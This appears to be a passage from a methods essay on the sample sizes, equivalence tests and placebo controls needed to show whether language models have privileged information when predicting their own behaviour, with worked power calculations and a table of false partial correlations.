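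Changing a prompt's wording can shift accuracy as much as the effect being studied. Zhuang and colleagues tried three prompt templates on 50 MMLU questions and found that each model's accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points, while compressing the models changed their accuracy by at most 3.2 points on any benchmark. With only 50 questions, the exact range across templates is uncertain, but a self-prediction advantage of 2 points under one wording may disappear under another.

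Retraining a model can change its scores more than choosing a different sample of test items does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed changed its scores by roughly twice the sampling error expected from 1,000 test items. But this is not a general rule. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found statistically significant differences more often than chance would produce on one benchmark, but less often on another.

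Suppose the accuracy gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across retraining runs of the cross-predictor. If the true gap is 5 points and the researcher trains only one cross-predictor, power cannot exceed about 70%, even with unlimited test items. With five cross-predictors and *q* = 0.2, about 830 items are enough for 80% power. This assumes the researcher knows the standard deviation, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. If the target model also needs training to predict itself, its runs add more variation.

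For a claim about models in general, the sample size is the number of models. If the self-prediction advantage averages 5 points and varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, a *t*-test needs about ten target models, plus enough items to measure each one precisely. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) takes this approach in a different comparison, averaging the results over random seeds for each of ten models and then running its test on the ten averages. Ten models from one family would provide less evidence than ten independent models, for the same reason that 50 items from one task provide less evidence than 50 independent items.

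### Showing that there is no advantage

A non-significant result does not show that an advantage is negligible, as Blandfort and Pawar acknowledged about their frontier-model results. To show that it is, researchers first need a margin, the smallest advantage that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) advises them to choose and justify it before they see the data. They can then use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out differences as large as the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, the test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

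For a margin of 2 points, *q* = 0.2 and a true gap of zero, the number of items is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.2/0.02² ≈ 4,280

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the interval can now cross either edge of the margin, so each edge is allowed only half of the 20% chance of failure. Singh's planning tables use 0.84, which would give about 3,090 items here but only 60% power.

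Equivalence is harder to show when the true gap is small but not zero. If the gap is 1 point, the interval has only 1 point of room on one side, and the study needs about 12,400 items. A stricter margin also requires more items. A 1-point margin takes about 17,100 items even when the true gap is zero.

Researchers often don't state a numerical margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that compressed models were as good as the originals, and none of them stated one. Some researchers instead calculate afterwards the smallest margin their data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but calls the results exclusion bounds rather than proof of equivalence. In one comparison, the bound was so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive.

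Two forecasts can be equally accurate and still contain different information, so a test showing equal accuracy would not rule out privileged information. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, with *q* = 0.2, the 90% interval for Llama's advantage over Qwen would run from about −1.8 to 0.6 points, which would pass such a test with a 2-point margin.

An equivalence test on the partial correlation addresses the question more directly. If the true partial correlation is zero, the test needs about 855 independent items for a margin of 0.1 and about 3,420 for a margin of 0.05. Either way, the conclusion covers only information that the self-prediction adds in a linear formula.

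### Bias that more items cannot remove

These calculations account for chance, but a large sample does not correct for a weak cross-predictor. In the earlier example of two noisy readers, both forecasts estimate the same public quantity with noise variance 0.5, and neither contains private information. If the outcome also has noise variance 1, the partial correlation between the outcome and the self-prediction is 0.32. About 78 items are enough to detect this false signal.

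A better cross-predictor reduces it:

| Noise variance of the cross-prediction | False partial correlation | Items that detect it with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 78 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 610 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 1,980 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 41,200 |

The average of ten cross-predictors described earlier has a noise variance of 0.05, which still produces a false partial correlation of 0.063. A study with 784 independent items, designed to detect a true partial correlation of 0.1, would find this false one significant about 42% of the time. With 10,000 items, it would almost always do so. Other ways of increasing precision have the same drawback. If the researcher removed all the noise from the outcome by averaging many answers per item, the false correlation in the first row would double to 0.63.

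The researcher therefore needs to show that the self-prediction adds more than a placebo forecast does, which takes many more items than showing that it adds something. When both partial correlations are small, the approximate number is

*n* = 7.85 × 2(1 − *r*ₛₚ)/(difference between the partial correlations)²

where *r*ₛₚ is the correlation between the self-prediction and the placebo after accounting for the cross-prediction. Suppose the self-prediction has a partial correlation of 0.15, the placebo has one of 0.10, and *r*ₛₚ is 0.3. About 350 independent items would show that the self-prediction adds something to the cross-prediction, but it takes about 4,400 to show that it adds more than the placebo. With ten items per task and a within-task correlation of 0.05, that becomes about 6,400 items from 640 tasks.

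Few researchers will be able to write 640 tasks, so most may have to settle for detecting a larger difference. A study needs only a quarter as many items and tasks to detect a difference of 0.10.

Money may be better spent on more cross-predictors than on a larger test set. Suppose a researcher has one cross-predictor with a noise variance of 0.5 and can afford either twice as many test items or nine more cross-predictors. Doubling the items reduces the standard error by about 30% but leaves the false correlation at 0.32. Averaging ten cross-predictors would reduce the false correlation to 0.063 if their mistakes were independent. Each of the ten could also serve in turn as the placebo, compared against the average of the other nine.
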